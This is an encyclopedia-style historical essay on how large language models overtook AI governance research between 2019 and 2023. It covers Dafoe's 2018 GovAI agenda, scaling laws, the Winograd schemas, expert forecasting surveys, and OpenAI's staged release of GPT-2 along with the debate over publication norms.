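# AI governance research overtaken by large language models, 2019–2023

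## AI governance research in 2018 and the arrival of large language models

AI governance research is the study of the norms, policies, laws and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence (AI). It took shape as a named field around 2017 and 2018. Large language models (LLMs) are neural networks that learn to predict text and that gain general abilities as developers make them larger. They became the leading kind of AI between February 2019, when the AI laboratory OpenAI announced GPT-2, and March 2023, when it released GPT-4. Those four years, the language-model turn, tested many assumptions that governance researchers had taken for granted.

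### The researchers

The political scientist Allan Dafoe directed the Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Oxford. It was part of the Future of Humanity Institute, where the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others had long been writing about machines far more capable than people. In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2018) laid out an agenda for the field and complained that scholars were paying its subject almost no attention. He also distinguished it from the related field of AI safety, where researchers work on the technical question of how to build AI, while governance researchers study the institutions and circumstances in which people build and use it.

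In its annual report, GovAI (2018) counted only five full-time researchers, a network of affiliates and a little over ten research outputs for the year. Dafoe spoke of "almost a dozen" people, presumably counting affiliates, in the interview *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). Money was less scarce than people, as the Open Philanthropy Project, an American grantmaker, had recently awarded the parent institute £13.3 million.

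Security analysts studied how AI might affect war and crime. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) examined how attackers might use AI against people, organizations and states. The report grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017. Its 26 authors worked at institutions including Oxford, Cambridge, OpenAI, the Center for a New American Security (a Washington think tank) and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital-rights group). At RAND, another think tank, Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn were studying whether AI could make nuclear war more likely.

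AI ethics scholars worried about systems already in use. At New York University's AI Now Institute, Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues (2018) focused *AI Now Report 2018* on who is accountable when an AI system harms someone. Much of their concern was about surveillance, and The Intercept (2018) highlighted their warning about "affect recognition", software that its makers claim can find hidden meaning in a person's face. Ethics scholars could also cite Joy Buolamwini's test of three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. MIT News reported that the programs were wrong 20.8, 34.5 and 34.7 percent of the time for darker-skinned women, and that two of them did barely better than chance for the darkest-skinned women.

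These circles feared different things, but their membership overlapped. Genevieve Fried co-wrote the AI Now report and commented on Dafoe's agenda. Gretchen Krueger, a research assistant on the AI Now report, co-wrote the 2020 paper on GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. Miles Brundage, first author of the report on malicious use, had moved from Oxford to OpenAI by early 2019 and was credited on OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the post that announced GPT-2. OpenAI had a policy team by then, so some of the people thinking about how to govern AI worked at the same company as the people building the models.

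### AI as it looked in 2018

The AI Index (2018), Stanford's yearly compilation of AI statistics, lists fifteen occasions on which machines had matched or beaten people. Ten were in games, from Othello in the 1980s to Dota 2, a team video game, in 2018. Three involved images (everyday photographs, skin lesions and prostate tissue), and the other two were in speech recognition and translation. The AI Index warned that the tasks were "highly specific" and that success at one was no evidence that a system could do anything else.

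The warning fitted the way these systems learned, because each was trained for a single task. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from DeepMind, learned which moves win by playing against itself for days. Image classifiers learned to label photographs from many examples that people had already labeled. Brundage and colleagues reported that the best systems had improved from about 70 percent correct on ImageNet, a standard test, to 98 percent in around five years, compared with 95 percent for people. This gave governance researchers immediate uses to worry about, since face recognition can help a government track its citizens or help a weapon select its target.

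Dafoe told Wiblin and Harris that he used to end conversations about AI by reassuring friends that there was still time, since machines could not beat people at Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. Dafoe had planned to take up AI after getting tenure, but he wrote to Bostrom instead of waiting.

Brundage and colleagues offered a rule of thumb for predicting which tasks machines would learn next. A task looked promising if it could be perfectly simulated, if signs of progress came quickly, if there was plenty of data on people doing it well, or if it didn't require broad common sense. Conversation met the data criterion because the web contains an enormous number of human examples, although it has no perfect simulator and requires a great deal of common sense.

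Language systems also showed early signs of progress. In May 2018 researchers released GLUE, a set of nine language tests meant to encourage systems not tailored to a single task. Within months the best entries had closed about half the gap between the first published baseline and ordinary human performance. But in the same AI Index, Francesca Rossi of IBM wrote that question-answering systems could not sustain a dialogue, and listed deep language understanding and common sense among the open challenges.

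### How a language model learns

Developers start with a large body of text and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network's parameters, or weights, start as more or less random numbers. The network receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The training program then computes a penalty, called the loss, which is high if the network gave the actual next token a low probability. It adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss, and moves on to more text. After billions of tokens, the network predicts well. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct answer is always the next token in the text.

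OpenAI trained GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, in this way on 8 million web pages. To get pages of decent quality, its staff used only those linked in posts on the forum Reddit that had received some approval from other users. The model could answer questions, summarize and translate at a rudimentary level without training aimed at those tasks.

This is because varied text contains many tasks that people have already carried out. A web page may give an English sentence and then its French version, and a network predicts the French words better if it can translate. Another page may pose a question and answer it, and the network predicts the answer better if it has stored the fact. Training rewards only prediction, but predicting enough different text well takes many skills. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) report in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that GPT-2's developers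 had filtered its training text to keep only English, but about ten megabytes of French slipped through, and the model could still do some translation between the two languages.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" (Brown et al., 2020) introduced GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Before then, getting good results on a language task usually meant training a general model further on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labeled examples of that task. Brown and colleagues left GPT-3's weights unchanged. They gave it an instruction, often followed by ten to a hundred worked examples, and let it continue the text, a method called in-context learning. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, GPT-3 got 64.3 percent right from the instruction alone and 71.2 percent with examples, beating systems trained specially for the quiz. On Natural Questions, a harder set, it got 29.9 percent with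 examples, while a specially trained model got 36.6 percent.

A bug in the filtering had let some test questions into GPT-3's training text, which could have raised these scores. Brown and colleagues judged the effect small on most tests, and flagged or dropped the results that looked inflated. They also left open whether the model learns a new task from the examples in its prompt or recognizes one it met in training. The difference hardly matters to a user, since one model could now do tasks that had each required separate training.

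### What scaling means

To scale a language model is to enlarge three things together: the number of parameters, the amount of training text, and the training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations spent on training. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured what this buys. They trained many models, from under a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion, and found that the loss fell along a smooth curve as each of the three quantities grew, provided the other two were not holding it back. The shape of the network, such as how deep or wide it was, made little difference within broad limits. For the number of parameters $N$, given enough text, the loss $L$ followed

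$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

where $N_c$ is a constant, about 88 trillion, that depends on details such as how the developers cut up the text. The small exponent means slow but dependable gains. Doubling the parameters brings the loss down to about 95 percent of what it was, and multiplying them by ten brings it to about 84 percent.

Kaplan and colleagues knew that the loss could not keep falling along their curve forever. Language is partly unpredictable, so no model can reach zero loss, and their own equations contradicted one another at around a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten. *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) records that later researchers got a better fit by adding a constant below which the loss does not fall. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the law as a local empirical model, not a universal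 theorem. It also stresses matching model size to the amount of training text, since a small model cannot absorb a huge text and too little text leaves a huge model undertrained.

In 2020, researchers did not yet know whether the curve would hold for much larger models. Some argued that adding hardware and data was the wrong path. Brown and colleagues extended the trend by another factor of a hundred in compute and saw only slight departures from it.

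The scaling law predicts a model's loss but not its abilities, which limits its use to anyone planning for AI. Taken at face value, the formula puts GPT-3's loss about 30 percent below GPT-2's. Nobody could have predicted from that figure that the larger model would do three-digit arithmetic or write news articles that people had trouble telling from human work. Kaplan and colleagues themselves noted that smooth improvement in the loss may hide apparent qualitative changes.

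### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

The main dates of the language-model turn are these:

- February 2019: OpenAI announces GPT-2 and at first holds back the full model.
- January 2020: Kaplan and colleagues publish the scaling laws.
- May 2020: OpenAI presents GPT-3, more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2.
- November 2022: OpenAI opens ChatGPT, a chat service running on a descendant of GPT-3, to the public.
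- March 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4.

As of December 2026, the strongest models work for long stretches on their own, often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and have solved famous open problems in mathematics.

In 2018, scaling was one of many proposed routes to advanced AI. *Advanced AI Governance*, a later literature review, lists ten, including simulating a human brain, imitating evolution, and giving a machine a robot body to learn with. It notes that scaling, also on the list, has drawn the most sustained attention in recent years. Researchers in 2018 had not settled which route would succeed, so they had to make an assumption.

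### Premises and what becomes of them

A premise is something that research takes as given about the technology, the actors or the public. *Advanced AI Governance* uses a related term, "strategic parameters", for the features of the world that determine which policies are suitable or even possible. For instance, advice on regulating a handful of companies is of little use if thousands of groups can build the same system.

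Some researchers stated their premises. Brundage and colleagues considered only technology that existed or was plausible within five years. Dafoe warned that part of his agenda would be wasted if AI improved suddenly in all areas. More often, readers have to infer a premise by asking what must be true for the advice to make sense.

Events undercut a premise when they contradict it and vindicate it when they bear it out. Either verdict needs a date, because the facts can change. Rossi's remark that machines could not sustain a dialogue was sound in 2018, but ChatGPT undercut it in November 2022. A premise that events have undercut can also become accurate again a few years later. Premises about systems that do not exist cannot be judged yet.

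A failed premise removes support for a conclusion without showing that the conclusion is false. Dafoe's old reassurance was that there was time because machines could not play Go. AlphaGo disproved the premise, which removed a reason to think there was time but did not prove that time was short. An argument with no other support is in trouble when its premise fails, but a study that supports its advice with several independent arguments can lose one and keep the advice. A study's definitions, surveys of opinion at a certain date and well-posed questions may never have depended on the premise. Later researchers likewise changed the formula in the scaling laws but kept the finding that loss falls predictably with size.

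A researcher can also correctly predict where the technology is going and still draw the wrong policy conclusions from that prediction.

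## The 2018 Oxford research agenda and the order in which abilities would arrive

Dafoe published his research agenda on August 27, 2018, a little over a year after the first draft and six months before GPT-2. The agenda is a useful record because he tried to list every question that might matter and often stated his assumptions. He wrote for readers who put extreme risks first, and he named four: a totalitarian government that AI makes very hard to remove, a war between great powers, powerful AI whose goals do not match human values, and competition so intense that everyone gradually gives up what they care about to stay competitive.

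### Three clusters and an opening scenario

Dafoe sorted his questions into three clusters and compared them to building a new city. The technical landscape covers what AI can do, what goes into making it, how fast it improves and how hard it is to make safe, and corresponds to the price and strength of steel. AI politics involves voters, firms, armies and states, and corresponds to the rivalry among developers, residents and businesses. Ideal governance is the set of institutions people would build if they managed to cooperate, and corresponds to the master plan. Dafoe admitted that he and his colleagues had done the least work on this last cluster. His slides *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance* add policy as a fourth heading, for turning long-term goals into near-term action.

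In the agenda, Allan Dafoe called the technical landscape a foundation for the other work, so a wrong belief about what AI would learn first could mislead anyone who built political analysis on it.

The agenda opens with a scenario set a year in the future, in which a leading laboratory sees signs of profound progress and concludes that a big push could give it superhuman AI in strategically important areas within 6 to 24 months. These areas might include lie detection, hacking, intelligence analysis, persuasion, engineering, science and perhaps AI research itself. The laboratory knows that breakthroughs are likely, but not which abilities will come first, how they will combine or how to build the system safely. Dafoe defines the AI governance problem as preparing for this scenario, along with every other high-stakes effect of advanced AI.

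The mixture of foresight and ignorance was realistic, since scaling laws later let laboratories foresee a better model but not what it would be able to do. Superhuman abilities did not arrive on that schedule. GPT-3 could write a plausible news article, but it could not match experts in the areas on Dafoe's list.

### Why the order mattered

Research on the order of abilities would be wasted if AI improved suddenly at everything. Dafoe cited writers who argued for and against such a jump, and noted that technology has usually advanced gradually and unevenly. If AI did the same, some abilities with radical effects on wealth or power would arrive far ahead of others, in separate specialized systems. It would then matter greatly whether AI that gives wise advice came before or after AI that can cripple an enemy with a surprise cyberattack.

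Specialized systems were the natural starting point for AI governance research in 2018. Dafoe described AI as approaching or surpassing people at translation, image classification, face recognition and driving, but still unable to answer simple common-sense questions such as Winograd schemas. He thought many kinds of transformative AI might arrive long before AI had common sense.

In the interview that Wiblin and Harris published, Dafoe argued that the algorithms of 2018 could cause extreme harm if they were given more data, sensors and computing power. One of his examples was a system that combines satellite images with undersea sensors to find most of the submarines that carry nuclear missiles. Nuclear powers count on those submarines to survive a first strike, so a system that found them could make the world much less stable, even if it could not hold a conversation.

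### The fall of the Winograd schemas

A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by only a word or two, and the difference changes what a pronoun refers to. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea to an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis. In it, city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they feared violence" or because "they advocated violence". Readers take "they" to mean the councilmen in the first version and the demonstrators in the second. Grammar allows either reading, so readers seem to rely on what they know about councils and protests.

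The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed such pairs as a test of machine understanding in 2010. The tester picks one sentence from each pair at random and asks what the pronoun refers to. A rule such as always choosing the nearest noun is right for one sentence in a pair and wrong for the other, so it scores 50 percent, the same as guessing. People score around 95 percent. The designers also tried to exclude pairs that a machine could solve by word association. For example, they ruled out a pair in which a racecar zooms past a school bus because it is going so "fast" or "slow", since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together.

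Dafoe's remark was fair when he made it. In the challenge's only contest, in 2016, the best of six systems scored 58 percent on a preliminary set of pronoun questions. Most of the other systems relied on hand-built knowledge and did no better than chance on new examples. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first better-than-chance score on the original schemas, 57.1 percent, to 2018.

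Scores then jumped in 2019. A system by Vid Kocijan and others reached 72.5 percent in May, and another team reached 90.1 percent in November, about fifteen months after Dafoe published the agenda. Both teams took language models trained on large bodies of text and trained them further on similar pronoun questions.

Kocijan and colleagues, two of whom had helped to build the Winograd Schema Challenge, concluded that solving it did not show common sense. Word association was enough to solve 37 of the 273 sentences in the standard set. In one, a tree crashes through a roof in a storm and the owner has to get it "repaired" or "removed". People repair roofs and remove trees, so a machine can work out what "it" refers to from word association alone. When other researchers scored the models more strictly and removed further clues of this kind, performance dropped significantly.

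An appendix to the agenda helps to explain what went wrong. Dafoe wanted forecasters to choose targets that reliably indicate something important. Let $E$ be the important event, here machines acquiring common sense, and let $Y$ be the target, here a human-level score on Winograd schemas. A good target has

$$P(\text{not } Y \mid \text{not } E) \approx 1 \quad \text{and} \quad P(Y \mid E) \approx 1$$

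For a target to be informative, machines should almost never reach it without the event and almost always reach it once the event has happened. Dafoe warned that a target is uninformative if machines can reach it some other way. If Kocijan and colleagues are right, Winograd schemas had this flaw, so machines' success on them in 2019 undercut Dafoe's example without proving that machines had common sense. Three years later, OpenAI released a machine that could discuss almost any subject with a stranger, an ability that would be harder to explain away.

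### Advisers came early

Dafoe thought that AI might empower citizens by giving each of them a personal adviser, which would help them take part in politics with better information and less effort. But he judged that such an adviser might be close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can reason broadly across domains, and would therefore probably come "relatively late in the sequence". ChatGPT arrived four years and three months after the agenda. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, nearly 53 percent of the population adopted generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, within three years.

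Even if ChatGPT was not the adviser he had in mind, such an adviser arrived only a few years later. Kocijan and colleagues complained in 2022 that language models often gave nonsensical or wrong answers, and bad advice does not leave a citizen better informed. But as of December 2026, models that can finish a skilled programmer's day of work can also explain a piece of legislation, though not always correctly.

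Dafoe had made two separate claims, that advisers are close to AGI and that AGI comes late. In a footnote he allowed that an AGI could in principle reason less well than an adult, because the concept is about breadth. GPT-3 and ChatGPT went a good part of the way towards meeting that standard, since each could do many different tasks, though often not very well. So he was probably right that advisers are close to AGI, but he was wrong to expect this breadth only after a series of superhuman specialists.

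Machine-learning researchers made similar mistakes about the order. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, asked them in 2016 when AI would reach 32 milestones. Dafoe was one of the paper's five authors. The median answers included:

| Milestone | Expected wait from 2016 |
|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well as a clothing-store employee | 5.6 years |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 9.6 years |
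| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 33.8 years |
| Routinely prove new theorems worthy of top mathematics journals | 43.4 years |

The respondents expected AI to fold laundry before it could write essays. But GPT-3 was writing convincing news articles by 2020, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) listed laundry folding among the tasks that, as of 2023, still required substantial progress in robotics.

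The forecasts for mathematics were less accurate. In 2023, after GPT-4's release, researchers still expected AI to take 27 years to solve long-standing open problems. AI had solved some famous ones by December 2026, about three years later.

### The unread internet

Dafoe did name the resource that made language models possible, digitized text. He wrote that one way AI might improve quickly was through an "overhang", a store of some crucial input that lies unused until a discovery makes it accessible. His examples of a data overhang were digitized science textbooks "waiting to be read" and the internet more generally.

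A footnote puts the logic into a formula. Suppose that progress $f$ depends on three inputs, and that the scarcest one sets the limit:

$$f(X, Y, Z) = \min(X, Y, Z)$$

If $Z$ is 1 while $X$ and $Y$ are 0, there is no progress and $Z$ is an overhang. Once $X$ and $Y$ also rise to 1, progress jumps to 1 even though $Z$ hasn't changed. For language models, $Z$ would be the text on the web, $X$ the computing power and $Y$ a method that can learn from unlabeled text. The scaling laws are similar in that a shortage of any one input holds a model back.

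Dafoe also wrote that many thinkers suspected a single core faculty lies behind most few-shot learning, the ability to learn a task from only a few examples. On this view, a machine with even a four-year-old's version of the faculty could use its superhuman memory and speed to learn new subjects quickly, and might then speed up progress on every other task.

GPT-3 was both a few-shot learner and unusually general, so the link between the two was real. But developers got both by training a larger network to predict more text, without having to discover a special ability first, and the model did not immediately lead to rapid progress everywhere else.

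These hits deserve only some credit, because Dafoe listed more than half a dozen mechanisms for rapid progress without ranking them, and a list that long had a good chance of including the right one. A reader in 2018 could not have used the list to bet on language models. It was better suited to the approach he recommended in Wiblin and Harris's podcast episode, which was to spread policy work across different risks and put some effort into any large risk that one cannot confidently rule out.

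He also left open whether progress would be gradual or sudden, and the answer depends on what one measures. The loss fell smoothly as models grew, but scores on Winograd schemas rose from barely above chance to nearly human in about a year. Models had broad but weak ability early on, then improved on many tasks together, which fits neither a long series of specialized systems nor a sudden leap to superhuman ability at everything.

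### The timeline and the surveys behind it

Dafoe wrote that AI experts saw about a 10 percent chance that AI would be better than all humans at all tasks within a decade, and about a 25 percent chance within two decades. He took the figures from the 2016 survey, in which Grace and colleagues wrote to 1,634 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences and received 352 replies. The survey defined "high-level machine intelligence" as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities for reaching it. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, which gave a 10 percent chance within nine years and a 50 percent chance within 45.

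Dafoe warned against relying on these numbers, because the respondents were not expert forecasters and nobody knew whether their probabilities were well calibrated. He added that more careful methods seemed to give a similar timeline.

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has repeated the survey. For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), it asked authors from the same two conferences almost identical questions. In 2023 it widened the survey to six publication venues.

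| Survey round | Respondents | 10 percent chance by | 50 percent chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2025 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2027 | 2047 |

AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* originally gave the 2022 survey's 50 percent date as 2059, and later data cleaning and code changes moved it by a year. Either way, the 50 percent date hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, although GPT-2 and GPT-3 appeared in those years. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a similar date, 2060, from a survey in late 2019 that used a slightly easier definition, requiring machines to do "every or almost every" task. A small group who had also answered in 2016 moved their date from 2062 to 2076, though the change was not statistically significant.

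Between 2022 and 2023, the 50 percent date for machines being able to do everything came 13 years closer. The release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 in the meantime is the obvious explanation, though the survey cannot prove it. Grace and colleagues found that adding venues to the survey had no notable effect on the answers. Surprisingly, expectations for individual tasks barely moved. The 32 tasks that appeared in both rounds came only one year closer on average, and 11 of them moved further away.

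The wording of the questions affects the answers even more than the year does. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when all tasks would be automated and others when all occupations would be. The forecast date for a 50 percent chance was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, even though the two questions seem to describe nearly the same event. Those asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made full automation seem more distant, but the researchers do not know what caused the gap.

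The researchers also asked about dates in two ways. Some people were given a probability and asked for a year, and others were given a year and asked for a probability. The first group put a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. The researchers averaged the two because they did not know which was more accurate. The wording cannot explain why the estimate has shortened since 2022, because even 34 years was shorter than the previous round's combined estimate of 37.

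Survey forecasts also depend on who answers. In 2016, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, while those from North America expected it in 74. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that such surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve.

More recent forecasts point to earlier dates. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* summarizes the responses to a 2024 round as "sooner than we thought". AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives a median of 2030 from an earlier edition of its online survey. That forecast covers only cognitive tasks and comes from self-selected respondents, so it does not continue the AI Impacts series.

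As of December 2026, no machine does every task better and more cheaply than people, and the first decade of Dafoe's forecast ends in August 2028. Whether or not such a machine arrives by then, the outcome would not prove a 10 percent forecast wrong. His near-term figure has held up better than the survey's 50 percent date, since the 2023 respondents still put the 10 percent point at 2027. He used the figure to argue that governance research should start immediately, and the later survey rounds strengthened that argument.

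### What became of the questions

Language models made obsolete the questions that assumed a long period of separate, specialized systems, such as which of these systems would transform the world first. Another was how to govern a period when machines are superhuman at surveillance, hacking and invention but cannot follow an ordinary conversation. Governments still need rules for face recognition and autonomous weapons, but they now have to write them when general-purpose models also exist.

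Dafoe wrote in the 2018 agenda that AGI would matter more as a strategic concept if its abilities arrived together and early. In a footnote he doubted both conditions and suggested that AGI might prove much harder to build than superhuman hacking or surveillance AI. By March 2023 GPT-4 had made these doubts look weak, and anyone using his framework should have moved general AI from the end of the sequence to near the beginning.

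Dafoe also asked whether AI advisers would strengthen citizens against the state, help rivals find compromises, or make people wiser. These were good questions, but the order in which he expected abilities to arrive gave researchers a reason to leave them for later. GovAI had five full-time researchers in 2018 and could not study everything at once. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made the questions urgent, and researchers had less time to answer them than they might have expected.

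Much of the agenda did not depend on which ability came first. Dafoe asked how performance scales with data, computing power and training time, and the scaling laws published 17 months later were a first answer. He asked how countries could verify that others were keeping an agreement on AI, and whether an international body should only set safety standards or should also inspect, enforce the rules itself, or control the most dangerous technology outright. He also asked how competition affects caution, since a developer that would gain a lot from being first has a reason to skimp on safety.

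Dafoe's question about the cost of safety is also still open. He described an easy case, in which preventing catastrophe adds perhaps 1 to 10 percent to the cost of developing a system, a medium case of 10 to 100 percent, and a hard case in which safety costs more than the system. If safety adds little to the cost, ordinary regulation may be enough. If it costs more than the system, governments may need much stronger institutions to make developers pay for it. He also listed "We don't know" as an option, which is still a reasonable answer in December 2026.

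## OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 and the debate over publication norms

Publication norms are shared expectations about what researchers publish, when, and to whom. In 2018, AI researchers expected one another to share nearly everything. In his Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, the legal scholar Toby Shevlane describes how researchers train a model, write a short conference paper about it, and upload the code and weights so that others can check the result and build on it. But a trained model is also a working tool that anyone who downloads it can use. Shevlane writes that such models have a kind of "diplomatic immunity" because people treat them as scientific knowledge and overlook the hazard.

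OpenAI announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019, but withheld the full model. Brundage helped write the announcement, and Dafoe commented on a draft. Both had written about the dangers of AI in general and were now considering those of a specific model. The decision to withhold it assumed that developers could control a technology by choosing what to publish, that few others would soon build the same thing, and that disinformation would be among the first harms.

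### The February announcement

OpenAI published a technical paper, the smallest version of GPT-2 and the code for generating text with it. It withheld the larger versions, the training data and the training code. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or fake posts, and automate spam and phishing.

The evidence for these dangers was mostly samples of the model's writing. On familiar subjects such as Brexit, the model produced reasonable text in about half of its attempts. It did worse on technical subjects, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. The closest thing to a demonstration of misuse was a version that OpenAI trained further on Amazon reviews, which could write a review for a given product category and star rating.

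OpenAI called its decision to hold back the model an experiment and admitted it might be wrong. It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work, so this would only limit who did so first and give people time to discuss the consequences. It promised to discuss the subject again in six months.

Many researchers disliked the decision. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, an open letter from an AI magazine, asked the company to reverse it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation took no position on whether OpenAI should have released the model, but objected to hinting at dangers without backing them up. Others suspected a publicity stunt. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a post on the site fast.ai, made a case for release because its author thought that side had received little careful attention. A "zero-day" is a software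 flaw unknown to the software's makers. Both sides of the debate continued to borrow ideas from computer security.

### Four models in nine months

OpenAI had trained GPT-2 in four sizes, and it released them one at a time.

| 2019 | Parameters | Released alongside |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Technical paper and text-generation code |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes |
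| August | 774 million | A six-month report and a model legal agreement for sharing |
| November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

In February OpenAI had promised further discussion but had not promised to release more models, and MIT Technology Review dates the change to a "staged release" to May. OpenAI reasoned that because larger models write more reliably, a developer can release a weak model, watch what people do with it, and use what it learns to decide whether to release the next. In May it judged that the 355-million-parameter version was riskier than the smallest one but much less risky than the largest, and that many groups could already train something similar. It also considered how much human effort misuse would take and how much demand there was for good uses.

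Researchers at four institutions studied the larger GPT-2 models before OpenAI released them to the public. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019), OpenAI's main account of the process, reports that each partner signed a non-commercial agreement, used a secure interface, or both. Cornell University researchers studied whether people believe the model's text. A center at the Middlebury Institute studied use by extremists, the University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied detection of the model's output.

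The Cornell researchers showed people news articles, and in one group 72 percent judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real New York Times articles. OpenAI reported this in August and said it made the company more cautious. According to a footnote, a person had generated the samples and chosen which to show, as a disinformation team might. The result therefore measures what a person and GPT-2 can do together. It is weaker evidence of what the model could do unsupervised and at scale, which was the original worry.

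A later Cornell survey rated the credibility of each model's output on a ten-point scale. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI treated the small final increase as a reason to release the full model in November. That was sensible, but most of the gain in credibility had already become public in August with the 774-million model.

The Middlebury researchers trained GPT-2 further on four ideologies (white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism) and got it to write propaganda for each. This showed that misuse was possible, but not that anyone was attempting it.

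GPT-2's output was hard to detect reliably. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95 percent of the full model's output, but at that rate most of a detector's flags can still be wrong if synthetic text is rare. If 100 of every 10,000 online articles were synthetic, a detector that caught 95 percent of them and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the human-written ones would flag 95 synthetic articles and 495 human ones, so only about one flag in six would be correct. With 99.9 percent accuracy on both kinds, about nine flags in ten would be correct. OpenAI thought a usable system would need accuracy of 99.9 percent or more. It released the detector anyway to help researchers, and conceded that this would also help people trying to evade it.

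OpenAI also watched websites and forums where people had organized disinformation and hate campaigns. Solaiman and colleagues sorted possible attackers into three tiers: unskilled people with few resources, people with moderate programming skills, and advanced groups, such as state-sponsored ones. In the first two tiers they found talk about misusing GPT-2 but almost no action. They thought press coverage of the announcement had caused much of the talk, which had declined by mid-May. They could not observe the advanced groups well, but they knew that several governments had experimented with the model. In November OpenAI concluded that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

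### The replications

By August, about six months after OpenAI announced GPT-2, the premise that few could build such a model no longer held. OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a similar model with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times the size of the one OpenAI was still holding back.

People who could build a model did not always publish it. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built Grover, a model designed to write fake news so that others could study how to detect it, and at first withheld the larger versions. The company Hugging Face also kept some of its models private. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, intended to publish a replica of GPT-2 but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. As of OpenAI's August report, nobody had publicly released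 a model the size of the full GPT-2.

This restraint ended soon afterwards, when two master's students at Brown University published their own version of GPT-2, partly to prove that it could be done. By November other groups had released larger models. Solaiman and colleagues accepted that secrecy was no longer workable, because OpenAI had already described the model and people who were determined enough could copy it.

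Jack Clark, who worked on the release at OpenAI and later joined its rival Anthropic, suspects that the caution backfired. In *GPT2, Five Years On*, an essay in his newsletter Import AI in June 2024, he suggests that fewer people would have replicated GPT-2 if OpenAI had simply released it, since fewer would have wanted to prove the company wrong. The Brown students' motives fit this explanation. Leahy's change of mind counts against it, because it shows that a request for restraint could work when someone argued for it. Scaling was also becoming attractive for reasons unrelated to how OpenAI handled the release, so some replicas would have appeared anyway.

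### When publishing helps attackers

The Brown students and other critics relied on the computer security argument that attackers will find a weakness anyway, so researchers should publish it and let defenders prepare. OpenAI also used security vocabulary when it called its approach "responsible disclosure", the field's term for telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether publishing a piece of AI research makes its misuse more or less likely. They left out the general benefits of open science, so on their account research that helps attackers may still be worth publishing.

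How much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from one another, and on whether they could apply it. Publication therefore most helps attackers who are skilled enough to use a result but not to discover it. In GPT-2's case, a well-funded intelligence agency could have trained its own model, and a casual troll would have struggled to run one. Release would have been more useful to someone between these extremes, such as a spammer with a competent programmer.

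Researchers often argue that their own paper makes little difference because somebody else will publish soon. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this argument because every laboratory could use it, and then everyone would publish. They recommend that researchers ask which decision they would want the whole field to make.

Defenders benefit from a publication if it tells them something new, people then work on a solution, an effective solution exists, and it can reach everyone who needs it. Software flaws tend to meet all four conditions. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers also have a good chance of finding a software flaw on their own, so keeping it secret provides less protection.

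In other fields, the weaknesses that research exposes can be harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system. Research on how to make a virus helps defenders only if they can develop a treatment or vaccine, and there is still no vaccine for HIV. Shevlane and Dafoe concluded that openness probably brings weaker security benefits in AI than in computer security.

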